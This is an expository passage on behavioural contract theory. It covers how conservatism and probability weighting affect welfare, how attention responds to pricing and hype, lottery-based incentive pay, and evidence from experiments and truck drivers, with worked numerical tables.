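At any given posted price, buyers who know only which half of the range they are in have the same average surplus as conservative buyers with α = 1/2, so the two rules are equally accurate. This is why both groups lost 1/96 when the agency set the price equal to cost. The two groups differ only in what a designer can achieve by changing the menu.

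*Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) ranks learning biases by how much harm they do, and the ranking holds for all decision problems, including those with nonlinear payoffs. After a single signal, one bias is less harmful than another if it distorts each possible signal less and in the same direction. Someone who gives all evidence half its proper weight is therefore better off than someone who gives it a third.

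The ranking can reverse after many signals. A person who under-reacts equally to all evidence eventually learns as efficiently as a Bayesian, because she only needs a fixed amount of extra evidence to be convinced, and that amount matters less as evidence accumulates. A person who gives good news even slightly more weight than bad does worse, however close both weights are to the correct ones, because every signal adds a new error. Frick and colleagues cite estimates that the students who learned about their IQ scores gave good news a weight of 0.27 and bad news a weight of 0.17. With enough feedback, the difference between these weights would do more harm than their both being low.

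### Whether the loss is real

All of these losses are calculated on the assumption that θ is the good's true value to the buyer. That assumption is easy to defend for conservatism, but if probability weighting is a preference, the good is worth w(θ) to her. Measured by w(θ), the surplus of the square-root buyers in the table is 0.153 instead of 0.060, and that of the Prelec buyers is 0.138 instead of 0.186. Comparing these buyers with accurate buyers would also no longer show the effect of an error, because the two groups would have different tastes.

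Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) write in *Behavioral Public Economics* that economists usually estimate how beliefs are distorted, then replace the distorted beliefs with objective probabilities to recover people's "true preferences". They warn that this can be circular. If a biased choice is one that conflicts with true preferences, and true preferences are those that unbiased choices reveal, economists can't use either definition to identify a mistake.

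They would defer to a person's choice unless two conditions both hold. First, she must choose differently when someone presents the options differently or offers a different menu. Second, one of the two choices, but not the other, must rest on a description of the options that contradicts information she already has.

Conservatism can meet both. After the twelve draws in the bookbag problem, a person who thinks she has a 75% chance of holding the mostly red bag might refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if she does. If someone showed her an urn with 97 winning balls out of 100, she would probably pay that price to bet on a draw from it. The two bets are about equally good, but she underestimates her chance of winning the first.

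A customer who knows that her chance of needing a tow bar is 10%, and still pays 0.15 for it, has not misdescribed anything. She may reverse her choice if she considers a hundred such purchases together, but that meets only the first condition. Bernheim and Taubinsky would then accept both judgments and give a range. If she is willing to pay 0.18 in one setting and 0.10 in the other, she clearly gains at a price of 0.09 and loses at 0.20, but at 0.15 her choices don't show whether she gains or loses. But if weighting comes from confusion about how the gamble works, as Oprea's experiments suggest it might, the second condition could also hold.

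Economists who study how people share risks often treat weighting as a preference. Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) use the weighting curve to represent an attitude to risk that the usual utility curve doesn't capture. They show that bets can then be efficient even among people who agree about the odds. If the customer above paid 0.15 for a ticket with a 10% chance of winning 1, both she and the seller would gain by their own standards.

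A public agency has another reason to use θ to measure welfare. Suppose it sells ten thousand tow bars at 0.15 each to customers with a 10% chance of needing one. The customers pay 1,500 in total and will almost certainly get benefits worth about 1,000. Someone who judges policies by their eventual results can call this a loss without claiming that any customer made a mistake. But ordinary insurance looks just as bad by this measure, since policyholders as a group pay in more than they get back. If the agency counts the security that insurance provides, it needs a reason not to count whatever these customers like about buying a small chance of a benefit.

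The evidence suggests that warranty buyers misjudge failure rates rather than act on a stable preference. Abito and Salant accept that welfare analysis gives no reason to object to overweighting a known probability, but they argue that these buyers overestimated an unknown one. Frequent shoppers judged failure rates accurately, and each warranty a household had bought in the past made it about 3 percentage points less likely to buy another. A stable preference should not fade with experience in this way, although frequent shoppers may differ from other households in more than what they know. In about a third of warranty returns, the household returned only the warranty and kept the product.

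Even a genuine error can come from a habit that serves a person well overall. Gossner and Steiner consider someone who remembers probabilities with some random noise and often has to choose between a gamble and a fairly good safe option. In their model, gambles come close to matching the safe option mostly when one outcome is very likely, because their values then vary most. As a result, remembering a small probability as even smaller is more likely to change her choice than remembering it as larger. She therefore does best if she remembers small probabilities as somewhat larger than they are. This habit costs her money when she buys a warranty, but removing it could cost her more in other decisions. Gossner and Steiner conclude that a bias alone does not justify intervening. An intervention may still help if whoever intervenes has information about the particular decision that the habit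 does not reflect, such as a regulator's knowledge of how often televisions break down.

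## When the contract itself affects how accurately people judge

A customer might buy a $15 air freshener without much thought but spend a weekend preparing to buy a car. The loss calculations so far leave out this difference in effort by assuming that people misperceive their types in the same way under every contract. If people take more care when a mistake would cost them more, changing the contract may also change how accurately they perceive their types.

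Balzer and Young model a person who chooses whether to be attentive. Attention lets her perceive her true type θ, but takes mental effort that lowers her payoff by κ. If she is inattentive, she perceives her type through the perception rule. She knows the contract but not yet her type when she decides, so she compares her average payoffs with and without attention. The value of attention is the difference between them before subtracting κ, and she is attentive if it exceeds κ.

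The value of attention is the loss from a single error, averaged over everyone. Let F(x) be the share of people whose true type is at most x, and G(x) the share whose perceived type is at most x. Then

value of attention = ∫q(x)[G(x) − F(x)]dx + ∫q(x)[x − e(x)]dG(x),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first term is what attention would be worth if perceptions were unbiased, and the second corrects for bias. Payments don't appear in the formula, because the quality schedule q determines them up to a constant, which a person pays whether she is attentive or not.

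### Which contracts make people careful

Attention has no value under a flat contract, which gives everyone the same quality at the same price, because a person who misjudges her type gets the same option as one who judges it correctly. Balzer and Young also prove the converse, that for any contract that isn't flat, attention has value under some perception rule.

With a posted price, the value of attention depends on the price. Suppose types are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and inattentive people are conservative with α = 1/2, so their perceived types lie between 1/4 and 3/4. At a price of 0.75, none of them buys. An attentive person would buy if her type were above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time, and would then gain 1/8 on average, so attention is worth 1/32. At a price of 0.25, all inattentive people buy, and attention is again worth 1/32 because it would keep the lowest quarter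 of types from overpaying. At 0.50, the average type, attention is worth nothing because conservatism never moves anyone's perceived type across the average.

| Price | Value of attention, conservative with α = 1/2 | Value of attention, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The price that makes an optimist most careful gives a conservative person no reason to be careful. Balzer and Young suggest that researchers could identify people's biases from such differences in how their perceptions respond to incentives.

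No menu can make attention worth more than the best single price does. The value of attention under a menu is the sum of its values for each separately priced unit of quality, so spreading the units over many prices only averages the values in the table. If the agency charges q²/2 for quality q, it spreads the units evenly over all prices from 0 to 1, and attention is worth 1/96 to a conservative person, a third of what it is worth when every unit sells at 0.75.

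For conservative people, prices of 0.25 and 0.75 both maximise the value of attention, so the designer could also sell some units at one price and the rest at the other. But every contract that maximises this value gives nothing to people who perceive a type below 1/4 and full quality to those who perceive a type above 3/4. Balzer and Young prove a similar result for every imperfect perception rule, with different cut-offs. A designer who wants people to judge carefully therefore has to give up some of the fine distinctions between types that a menu is meant to make.

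### When a corrective price makes people too careful

Attention can also be wasteful. In the earlier example of a good that costs 1/4 to produce and people who perceive √θ, the people who should buy are those with true types of at least 1/4. Only these people buy at a price of 1/4 if people are attentive, or at the public agency's corrective price of 1/2 if they are not. Total surplus before subtracting κ is 9/32, or 0.281, either way, so any κ people incur is wasted.

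But at a price of 1/2, attention is worth 1/32 to each buyer. An inattentive person with a type between 1/4 and 1/2 pays more than the good is worth to her, and attention would prevent this. Preventing it adds nothing to total surplus, because the overpayment goes to the agency. If κ is below 1/32, people are attentive, and those with types between 1/4 and 1/2 stop buying a good that is worth more to them than it costs to make. Total surplus falls to 1/4 − κ. Balzer and Young call this problem over-attention.

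The agency can either lower the price until attention is no longer worth κ, accepting that some people with types below 1/4 will buy, or sell at cost and let people be attentive. At a price p, buyers with types between p² and p overpay, so attention is worth p²(1 − p)²/2. Under the first option, the agency chooses p so that this equals κ. At a price of 1/4, attention is worth 9/512, or about 0.018. If κ is lower than that, the agency does best to sell at cost.

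| κ | Best single price | Are people attentive? | Total surplus, after any κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.25 | yes | 0.271 |
| 0.018 | 0.25 | indifferent | 0.264 |
| 0.020 | 0.28 | no | 0.266 |
| 0.025 | 0.34 | no | 0.272 |
| 0.031 or more | 0.50 | no | 0.281 |

Total surplus rises with the attention cost κ between 9/512 and 1/32, because the agency can raise its price towards 1/2 without making people attentive. (Balzer and Young print the upper end as 9/32, but their own figures imply 1/32.) If perceptions are unbiased, total surplus can never rise with κ. The agency then sells at cost, so a mistaken purchase wastes resources instead of just moving money to the agency, and a buyer gains exactly as much from attention as society does.

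A menu does slightly better than these prices, which the paper presents as the best contract. Suppose κ is 0.02. The agency could give everyone a 36% chance of getting the good free, and charge 0.32 to make it certain. Inattentive people would pay the 0.32 if their true type was at least 1/4. Attention would be worth exactly 0.02 to them, because the free chance involves no decision they could get wrong. Total surplus would be 0.270, compared with 0.266 at the best single price. With menus like this one, the agency should start keeping people inattentive once κ reaches 1/64, a little below 9/512. Surplus still rises as κ increases from 1/64 to 1/32.

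Over-attention is common with both conservatism and probability weighting. If everyone follows the same strictly increasing rule, as they do under these biases, a corrective menu can always recover the whole surplus, so attention has no social value. But the menu usually gives people a private reason to be attentive, and those with a low enough κ will be. An exception is a good that costs 1/2 to make, which the conservative people above already buy correctly when it is priced at cost.

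### Two ways for a seller to make buyers attentive

A profit-seeking seller who provides quality q at a cost of q²/2 may prefer attentive buyers. He earns 0.083 per potential buyer from accurate buyers but only 0.070 from conservative ones with α = 1/2. He also earns 0.070 from the unbiased group in the previous section whose perceived types have the same spread as the conservative buyers'. If he can't affect how attentive these last two groups are, he offers them the same menu, but if he wants them to be attentive, he has to treat them differently.

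The seller's ordinary menu for accurate buyers spreads the units of quality evenly over prices from 0.50 to 1. Under this menu, attention is worth 1/32 to an unbiased buyer and 1/96 to a conservative one. If κ is above this value to the buyer but not too high, the seller changes the prices of some units to make attention worth more.

Unbiased buyers of this kind lose the most from mistakes at a price of 0.50, where attention is worth 1/16. The seller therefore moves some of his expensive units to prices between 0.50 and 0.75, which benefits everyone who buys. Balzer and Young call this a carrot. For conservative buyers, attention is worthless at 0.50 and most valuable at 0.75, so the seller moves units from both above and below 0.75 to exactly that price. This makes buyers worse off on average, and Balzer and Young call it a stick. The table shows one example of each, with attentive buyers'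 surplus before subtracting κ.

| | Ordinary menu | Carrot, unbiased buyers with κ = 1/24 | Stick, conservative buyers with κ = 1/48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units priced between 0.50 and 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Units priced at exactly 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Units priced above 0.75 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Quality for type 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Quality for type 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Surplus of type 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
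| Average buyer surplus | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Seller's profit | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The stick leaves the average price of a unit unchanged, but attentive buyers lose from it because they were buying the cheap units and mostly skipping the expensive ones. A buyer of type 0.8 gets more quality than before, but pays so much more for it that her surplus falls.

The seller can no longer tell from sales figures alone which menu to offer, since both groups buy the same things when they are inattentive. If he offers the carrot to conservative buyers, he gives up profit on units that don't make them attentive.

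### How a buyer can gain from hype

Hype hurts buyers if they can't avoid it, because the seller charges more when a share h of them will buy at any price. If buyers can pay κ to resist hype, the seller must also consider that a high price could lead them to do so.

A hyped buyer makes a mistake whenever her true type is below the price p, so the value of attention is hp²/2. Suppose h = 1, so that every inattentive buyer is hyped, and κ = 1/32. Buyers stay inattentive at any price up to 1/4. At a price of 1/4 the seller sells to everyone and, because the good costs nothing to produce, earns 1/4. If he charged more, buyers would become attentive, and the most he could earn is also 1/4, at a price of 1/2. Balzer and Young assume that he breaks this tie by keeping buyers inattentive. Buyers then have an average surplus of 1/4, twice the 1/8 they would get without hype.

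Hype commits buyers to buying, so everyone gets the good, which costs nothing to make. The seller keeps the price low to avoid making buyers attentive, so buyers get a share of the extra surplus. Buyers need both effects to benefit. If κ were above 1/2, the seller could charge fully hyped buyers 1 without making them attentive, and those buyers would lose 1/2 on average.

The seller would prefer less hype in this example. If he could reduce h from 1 to 1/4, he could raise his price to 1/2 without making buyers attentive. His revenue would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, while buyers' surplus would fall from 0.25 to 0.09. Balzer and Young show that whenever κ is below 9/128, or about 0.07, the buyer would choose some hype, and more than the seller would. They warn that a seller who helps customers resist hype, for example with a generous returns policy, may be doing it for profit.

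This surprising result depends on some favourable assumptions. The gain comes from selling to everyone, which would be wasteful if the good were expensive to make. The seller must also know κ and h well enough to price just below the point where buyers become careful. If buyers differed in κ, a price low enough to keep all of them inattentive might be too low to be worth charging. When κ is above 9/128, buyers are best off with no hype.

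### Whether people can foresee their own bias

The model assumes that a person can predict how badly she will judge but cannot use this knowledge to correct her judgment. This seems odd at first, since someone who knew that she perceived √θ could correct for it without incurring κ. Balzer and Young explain this by dividing the person into two selves. A planner knows about the bias and decides whether to take control, while an inattentive "doer" forms the perception and never questions it. Somewhat similarly, someone who knows she buys too much when hungry may eat before going to the supermarket because she couldn't easily correct each purchase in the shop.

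Other interpretations avoid the puzzle because different people fill the two roles. An employer who knows that its staff misjudge candidates may decide whether training them is worth the money, or a friend may decide whether to offer unwelcome advice. κ can also be a payment, such as the fee for a surveyor who inspects a house before the buyer makes an offer. The assumption is easiest to accept here, because the buyer knows she can't judge the roof herself.

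Even so, the planner has to know the perception rule, how common each type is, and how the contract turns errors into losses. Balzer and Young say that whether people weigh the costs and benefits correctly is an empirical question. Evidence that people try harder when more is at stake supports the model only if trying harder also removes the bias and people foresee how much they will gain from it.

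### Experiments on stakes and bias

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that effort often fails to remove bias, in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems known to produce errors. Some students could earn a normal laboratory bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn a hundred times as much, more than the median participant's monthly income. Every student had first worked on a different kind of problem for no bonus.

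Some problems tested base-rate neglect. For example, the students judged how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer when only 1% of women have it. In the Wason task, they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They also answered trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, although the answer that comes to mind is 10.

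The larger bonus raised the time students spent on a problem by 39%. It did much less for their answers:

| Task | Correct with normal bonus | Correct with bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as frequencies with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Wason task, about drinking age | 59% | 62% |

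Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The larger bonus did not weaken anchoring. With either bonus, students' estimates of unrelated quantities were about 5 points higher when a random number was 10 points higher. Researchers and students who knew the field had predicted, on average, that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

Enke and colleagues conclude that these errors mostly come from not knowing how to think about the problem. Within each treatment, an extra minute of work was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of a correct answer. They also see the results as evidence against theories in which bias is a sensible way to save effort. In Balzer and Young's terms, the students put in more mental effort but still didn't perceive the truth.

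The experiment did not include conservatism or probability weighting, for which the evidence is less thorough. Phillips and Edwards found that students remained conservative when paid for accuracy, though they used ordinary payments. In Oprea's experiments, the usual weighting pattern was weaker among students who faced stakes five times as high, but these students also came from a different group than the main participants.

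The car buyer in Balzer and Young's main example goes wrong because she doesn't check the engine, a mistake she could avoid by preparing a list. But the students in Nairobi already had all the information they needed and had to reason about it correctly. Their improvement on the trick questions, where checking the obvious answer shows that it is wrong, suggests that incentives help most when people only need to stop and check. The model is therefore more convincing for a buyer who overlooks the engine than for a customer who has all the evidence about her chance of buying a caravan and combines it badly.

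Incentives may also reduce bias that comes from wanting to believe something. In Zimmermann's (2020) *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, students took an IQ test and learned how they compared with three randomly chosen members of their group. Bad news at first lowered their confidence that they were in the top half by about 14 percentage points. A month later the drop was only about 4 points, while the effect of good news lasted. Students were also worse at remembering bad news. When Zimmermann warned students right after the feedback that they would need an accurate estimate in a month, the drop after bad news was still about 16 points at that time.

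This supports the model better, since expecting to need accurate beliefs did make the students' beliefs more accurate. But the students only had to remember something they had already understood. The result also doesn't show that they weighed the effort against the benefit, because the announcement may just have reminded them to keep the feedback in mind.

Strong incentives don't always have this effect outside the laboratory. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with high-powered incentives and learned their relative performance each time. The managers still made overconfident predictions and remembered their past results as better than they were. One possible reason is that large rewards for performance don't necessarily make accurate beliefs valuable. If a manager would work the same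 way whatever she thought of her chances, the value of attention would be zero, as it is under a flat contract, even if the prize were large.

*Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether people correctly weigh the effort that attention takes. Its three experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, studied tools that make attention easier. One offered a planning tool to people taking an online course, another sold reminders to complete a survey, and the third let people pay for an easier version of an equation-checking task. A person who understands her own attention should want such help more as the reward for success rises. In all three experiments, demand rose with the reward, but by less than the theory predicts. Experience and feedback did not reliably fix this.

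People therefore seem to respond to the value of attention in the right direction but too weakly. This would make over-attention less of a problem, because the agency could charge a corrective price without making as many people careful. It would also make hype more dangerous. In the example with h = 1 and κ = 1/32, if buyers take only half of the value of attention into account, the seller can raise his price from 0.25 to 0.35 before they become careful, and their surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If buyers take less than four ninths of that value into account, they are worse off than without hype.

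## Paying for effort when workers misjudge their chances

So far the hidden fact has been something about the person, such as how likely she is to need a tow bar. But employers often can't see how hard someone works, so they can only pay for results, which depend partly on luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Here, a contract is incentive compatible if the worker believes she does best by making the effort the employer wants.

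Suppose a saleswoman at the car dealership gets a $100 bonus if she meets a monthly target, and extra effort raises her chance of meeting it from 50% to 60%. If she is indifferent to risk and uses probabilities accurately, the effort is worth $10 to her. If she instead weights probabilities according to the Prelec curve from earlier sections, it seems worth only about $7, though it would seem worth almost $21 if it raised her chance from 90% to 100%. The dealer therefore has to check that the bonus is large enough to motivate the effort, given how she weights probabilities, and this depends more on the slope of the curve than on its height.

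Conservatism also weakens incentives. If the saleswoman's estimates of her chances with and without effort move only halfway from a common average to the truth, she thinks effort adds 5 percentage points instead of 10, and the dealer has to double the bonus to motivate her. If she instead overestimates both chances by the same amount, the job looks more attractive to her, but effort looks no more worthwhile.

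### Paying by lottery

In the standard theory, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1979, pay that depends on results motivates people but exposes them to risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it. González-Jiménez argues that extra risk can help when workers distort probabilities. He replaces a contract that pays t for a result with one that pays t/r with probability r and nothing otherwise. With r = 0.10, a commission of $50 per car becomes a 10% chance of $500. The employer still pays $50 per car on average, but a saleswoman who weights a 10% chance as if it were 18% feels as if she is earning $90.

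His main result is that the lottery improves on the original contract if and only if w(r) > u(r), where u is the utility of money, scaled so that the largest possible payment has a utility of 1. The worker's liking for long shots must outweigh the risk aversion that comes from her curved utility. If her utility is linear, the condition becomes w(r) > r, so the employer must choose a probability that she overweights. That means any r below 1/e, or about 0.37, on Prelec's curve with β = 1 and α below 1, and any r at all for an optimist with a curve like √p. No r works for a risk-averse worker who uses probabilities accurately.

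The u(r) in the condition is odd, because r is a probability and u applies to amounts of money. The lottery is better than a certain payment of t if w(r)u(t/r) exceeds u(t), so w(r) has to exceed u(t)/u(t/r). If utility is a power function, x^k, this ratio is r^k whatever the payment, which is the same as u(r). With r = 0.10 and k = 0.88, the threshold is 0.13, and a weight of 0.18 exceeds it. With k = 0.7, the threshold is 0.20, and the same weight is too low. For other utility functions, the threshold depends on the size of the payment, so u(r) can't replace it in general.

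With linear utility, the lottery multiplies the apparent reward by w(r)/r. On the Prelec curve this is 1.8 for a 10% chance and 6.7 for a 1% chance, and it keeps growing as r falls. Taken literally, the model implies that the employer should offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize. González-Jiménez avoids this by capping payments. An employer would have another reason to avoid such extreme lotteries, since estimates of the curve disagree most about very small probabilities.

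### When results also depend on luck

The saleswoman collects the lottery prize only if she meets her target and then wins the draw. Let p be her chance of meeting the target. González-Jiménez assumes that workers reduce compound lotteries, meaning they combine the two risks into a single chance, rp, before weighting it. The weight should then be w(rp), but his derivation replaces this with w(r)w(p), citing the same assumption, which does not justify the step. The two expressions are equal for all probabilities only if w has the power form p^c. They differ on any inverse-S curve, the shape his experiment relies on. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.5, for example, the Prelec curve gives w(rp) = 0.13 and w(r)w(p) = 0.08.

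The table compares a $100 bonus with a 10% chance of $1,000 for meeting the same target. It shows how much the extra effort seems to be worth on the Prelec curve.

| Effect of effort on the chance of success | $100 bonus | Lottery, using w(rp) | Lottery, using w(r)w(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 10% | $17.9 | $67.3 | $32.1 |
| From 50% to 60% | $6.9 | $11.1 | $12.4 |
| From 90% to 100% | $20.7 | $8.9 | $37.0 |

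In the last row, the lottery should make the saleswoman work less, even though she overweights the 10% chance. Under the ordinary bonus, her effort turns a likely success into a certain one, and people overreact to such changes. Under the lottery, her effort only raises her overall chance of winning from 9% to 10%, where the weighting curve is flatter.

If she combines the risks and values money at face value, a bonus of B paid by lottery is worth (B/r)w(rp) to her. A small increase in p raises this at the rate Bw′(rp), where w′ is the slope of the curve, compared with Bw′(p) for the ordinary bonus. So the correct condition for the lottery to motivate her more is that the curve is steeper at rp than at p. Knowing whether w(r) exceeds r isn't enough to tell whether this holds.

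Much of the theory still holds. On Prelec's inverse-S curves, w(rp) is never below w(r)w(p), so a worker with linear utility who overweights r still prefers the lottery contract to the original. The employer can count on her to accept it, but not always to work harder.

The effort result also holds if luck plays no part in her output, because r is then the only probability she has to weight. González-Jiménez used this simpler model for his main results in a 2021 version of the paper and kept it as an extension in *Supplement to “Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities”* (2024). The result also holds for a worker who evaluates the draw and her own results as separate gambles instead of combining them, since w(r)w(p) is then the correct weight.

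Luck does no harm either if pay is a fixed amount per unit and effort adds the same number of units however lucky she is. Selling one more car then earns her one more payment whenever she wins the draw. The weight on that payment is exactly w(r), however random the rest of her sales are.

For bonuses paid for meeting a target, González-Jiménez recommends high targets, arguing that workers overweight a small chance of getting the bonus. He compares how much workers like each contract and infers that they will work harder under the one they prefer. On the Prelec curve, someone with a 20% chance of the bonus gives it a weight of 0.26, so she overvalues the contract. But the curve's slope there is 0.70, which is below 1, so she undervalues the increase in her chance from extra effort. She would overvalue that increase only if her chance were below about 7% or above about 83%.

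### An experiment with sums

González-Jiménez tested lottery pay on 172 students at Tilburg University. The students added sets of five two-digit numbers in ten four-minute rounds. One group earned €0.25 for every correct sum. For the other groups, the computer drew one, three or five rounds at the end and paid only for those rounds, at a higher rate, so that the expected cost of a correct sum was about the same in every group.

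This task suits the theory fairly well because a student who works harder solves more sums, and luck doesn't decide whether she gets past an all-or-nothing target. Afterwards, the experimenter measured each student's utility and weighting curve with Abdellaoui's two-step method. About three quarters had linear utility. The third column of the table multiplies the pay per sum by the average weight students gave to the chance of a round counting.

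| Rounds that count | Pay per correct sum | Apparent pay per sum | Average correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | €0.25 | €0.25 | 81.4 |
| Five | €0.50 | €0.24 | 83.8 |
| Three | €0.85 | €0.31 | 87.9 |
| One | €2.50 | €0.63 | 98.1 |

Students with a 10% chance of pay in each round solved 17 more sums (21%) than those on the piece rate, a difference of half a standard deviation (t = 2.37, one-sided p = 0.010). With only about 43 students in each group, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 31 sums. The 10% group also solved 17% more sums than the 50% group (one-sided p = 0.014). Its lead over the 30% group was less certain (one-sided p = 0.071).

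One prediction failed. González-Jiménez expected, based on the curves in earlier studies, that students would underweight a 50% chance and so work less than they would for a piece rate. They solved slightly more, although the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.69). The students' own curves make this less surprising, because they gave 50% an average weight of 0.48. They gave 10% a weight of 0.25, more than most earlier studies would suggest.

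The result depends on students thinking about one round at a time. In the 10% group, the computer drew exactly one of the ten rounds to count, so a student who solved ten sums in every round would earn €25 whichever round it drew, just as she would on the piece rate. Anyone who considered the ten rounds together would have seen hardly any risk to overweight. González-Jiménez cites evidence that participants in such experiments treat rounds separately, but an employee paid this way every month has more opportunity to consider several months' pay together.

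The piece rate also carried risk. At the end, a die roll decided whether students were paid for the sums or for the choices that measured their weighting curves, so in every group the sums had only a 50% chance of counting towards pay. González-Jiménez considers this harmless because students weighted 50% almost accurately. But if students combined all the risks, they were comparing a 5% chance of payment with a 50% chance, instead of a 10% chance with certainty.

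He attributes the extra work to likelihood insensitivity rather than optimism. He fitted a straight line to each student's weights and classified the 96 students whose lines had a slope between 0 and 1 as insensitive. Under the 10% scheme, insensitive students solved about 22 more sums than piece-rate students who were not insensitive. The other students under the 10% scheme solved about 8 more than that group, but the difference was not significant. Splitting students by optimism showed no such pattern.

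Each of those estimates has a standard error of 8 to 10 sums, so the fact that only one is significant doesn't show that the two groups responded differently. The supplement also measures insensitivity on a continuous scale. Within the 10% group, more insensitive students should have given the 10% chance more weight and worked harder, but they didn't solve more sums. The experiment is decent evidence that a small chance of high pay can increase effort, but only suggestive evidence about why.

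### Stock options for ordinary employees

Companies already use a form of lottery pay, the employee stock option. It lets employees buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it may pay a lot if the share price soars and nothing if it falls. Spalt (2013), in *Probability weighting and employee stock options*, reports that firms with more volatile share prices grant more options to employees below executive level. This is hard to explain with standard theory, in which risk-averse employees should want less of their pay in a riskier form.

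In Spalt's model, a risk-neutral firm bargains with an employee who weights probabilities. Suppose an option has a 5% chance of paying $1,000. It costs the firm $50 on average, but an employee whose weights follow the Prelec curve would give up as much as $130 in salary for it. The model fits the actual grants well when Spalt uses standard laboratory estimates of people's preferences.

This evidence concerns which pay packages employees accept, not how hard they work. González-Jiménez notes that Spalt leaves out the incentive constraint. That omission seems reasonable for most employees, since one clerk's work barely moves the share price. *Employee Stock Options Incentive Effects* does model incentives, for employees who are loss-averse and weight probabilities, and also predicts that they may value options above their average payoff. But neither pattern requires probability weighting, because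 employees who were too optimistic about their own firm would also accept its options in place of salary.

### Truck drivers who expect too many miles

The best workplace evidence on false beliefs comes from truck drivers. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 newly trained drivers at a large American trucking firm that paid by the mile. Every week for up to two years, the drivers were asked through the truck's computer how many miles they expected to drive in the next pay week.

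At first the drivers overestimated their weekly mileage by about 500 miles, a quarter of what they actually drove. The gap shrank slowly, and after 100 weeks it was still 150 to 200 miles. The departure of realistic drivers doesn't fully explain this, because the pattern was similar among those who stayed for at least 75 weeks. Drivers' miles varied so much from week to week that they beat their own forecasts about a third of the time, which probably made the error harder to notice.

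Drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions. They earned nothing for accuracy, so they might have been reporting what they hoped for. Hoffman and Burks therefore ran an experiment with 272 drivers at a second firm, some of whom could earn up to $10 a week, and later up to $50, for accurate forecasts. Neither amount changed the forecasts significantly. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but they do rule out one large enough to eliminate the average error of 250 miles.

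The drivers start out overconfident. Conservatism alone can't produce this overconfidence, because if conservative drivers started from the correct average, their errors would cancel out across the firm.

The slow correction is consistent with conservatism. Suppose a driver's initial uncertainty about his long-run average has a standard deviation of 300 miles, and his weekly miles vary around that average with a standard deviation of 700. If his initial estimate was 500 miles too high and he followed Bayes' rule, it would be only about 26 miles too high after 100 weeks. For it to still be 175 miles too high, he would have to treat each week's result as a tenth as informative as it was. These figures are only illustrative, but Hoffman and Burks's estimates also imply that drivers learn much more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, from an initial bias of about a third of a driver's underlying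 productivity.

The forecasts can't show whether drivers under-react to all news or mainly to bad news, because most drivers expect too much and so most of their news is bad. Hoffman and Burks point out that forgetting bad weeks would look much the same as believing that every week is uninformative.

These beliefs affect who stays. Among drivers with the same record, one who expected to drive 100 more miles a week was about 6% less likely to quit. This matters to the firm because it paid for the drivers' training, which can cost several thousand dollars at a private school. In return, drivers agreed to stay for 12 months or pay a penalty of $3,500 to $4,000. The firm collected only about 30% of the penalties it was owed, so it could not rely on them to recover the cost of training. Overconfidence helped the firm recover that cost by keeping drivers in the job.

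Hoffman and Burks then simulated giving drivers accurate beliefs. Drivers would be moderately better off because they would make better decisions about when to leave, but the firm's profits would fall substantially. An earlier version, *Worker Overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks 2017), suggests that the effect may be critical for firms that make large initial investments in training.

The firm benefits from the combination of overconfidence and conservatism. Overconfident drivers who learned quickly would correct their forecasts within months and could leave soon after the firm had trained them. If drivers were conservative but started from accurate beliefs, some good ones would underrate themselves and leave too early. The model has no effort decision, so it can't be used to tell whether overconfident drivers work harder. Drivers paid by the mile have no obvious reason to, because an extra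 mile earns the same amount whatever total a driver expects.

### Whether these contracts exploit workers

González-Jiménez calls lottery contracts exploitative because they lead a worker to exert more effort than she would if she used probabilities accurately. Her expected pay per unit stays the same, so the harm comes entirely from the extra effort. Suppose, for example, that luck does not affect output, that producing e units costs a worker e²/2 in effort, that the employer pays her 1 per unit on average, and that each unit is worth 2 to him. In the table, the worker's surplus is her average pay minus her effort cost.

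| Pay scheme | Output | Worker's surplus | Employer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10% lottery, weight 0.18 | 1.79 | 0.19 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| 10% lottery, weight 0.25 | 2.50 | −0.63 | 2.50 | 1.88 |

The lottery makes the worker worse off, but the employer gains more than she loses. Total surplus rises because she was working too little under a piece rate below the value of her output. With a weight of 0.18, the employer could fully compensate her and still gain from the lottery. He doesn't need to, because she thinks the lottery has raised her surplus from 0.50 to 1.60. He could even cut her basic salary and she would still accept. With the average weight that the Tilburg students gave to a 10% chance, she would be better off not working at all.

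If probability weighting is a preference, the 1.60 is her real surplus and she has a better job than before. This defence is weaker for regular wages, which are repeated gambles that average out over a career, than for a single grant of stock options. It is weaker still if the effect comes from insensitivity, which is hard to defend as a taste. González-Jiménez also suspects that workers would eventually reject such contracts because the effort is so burdensome, even if they never discovered their bias.

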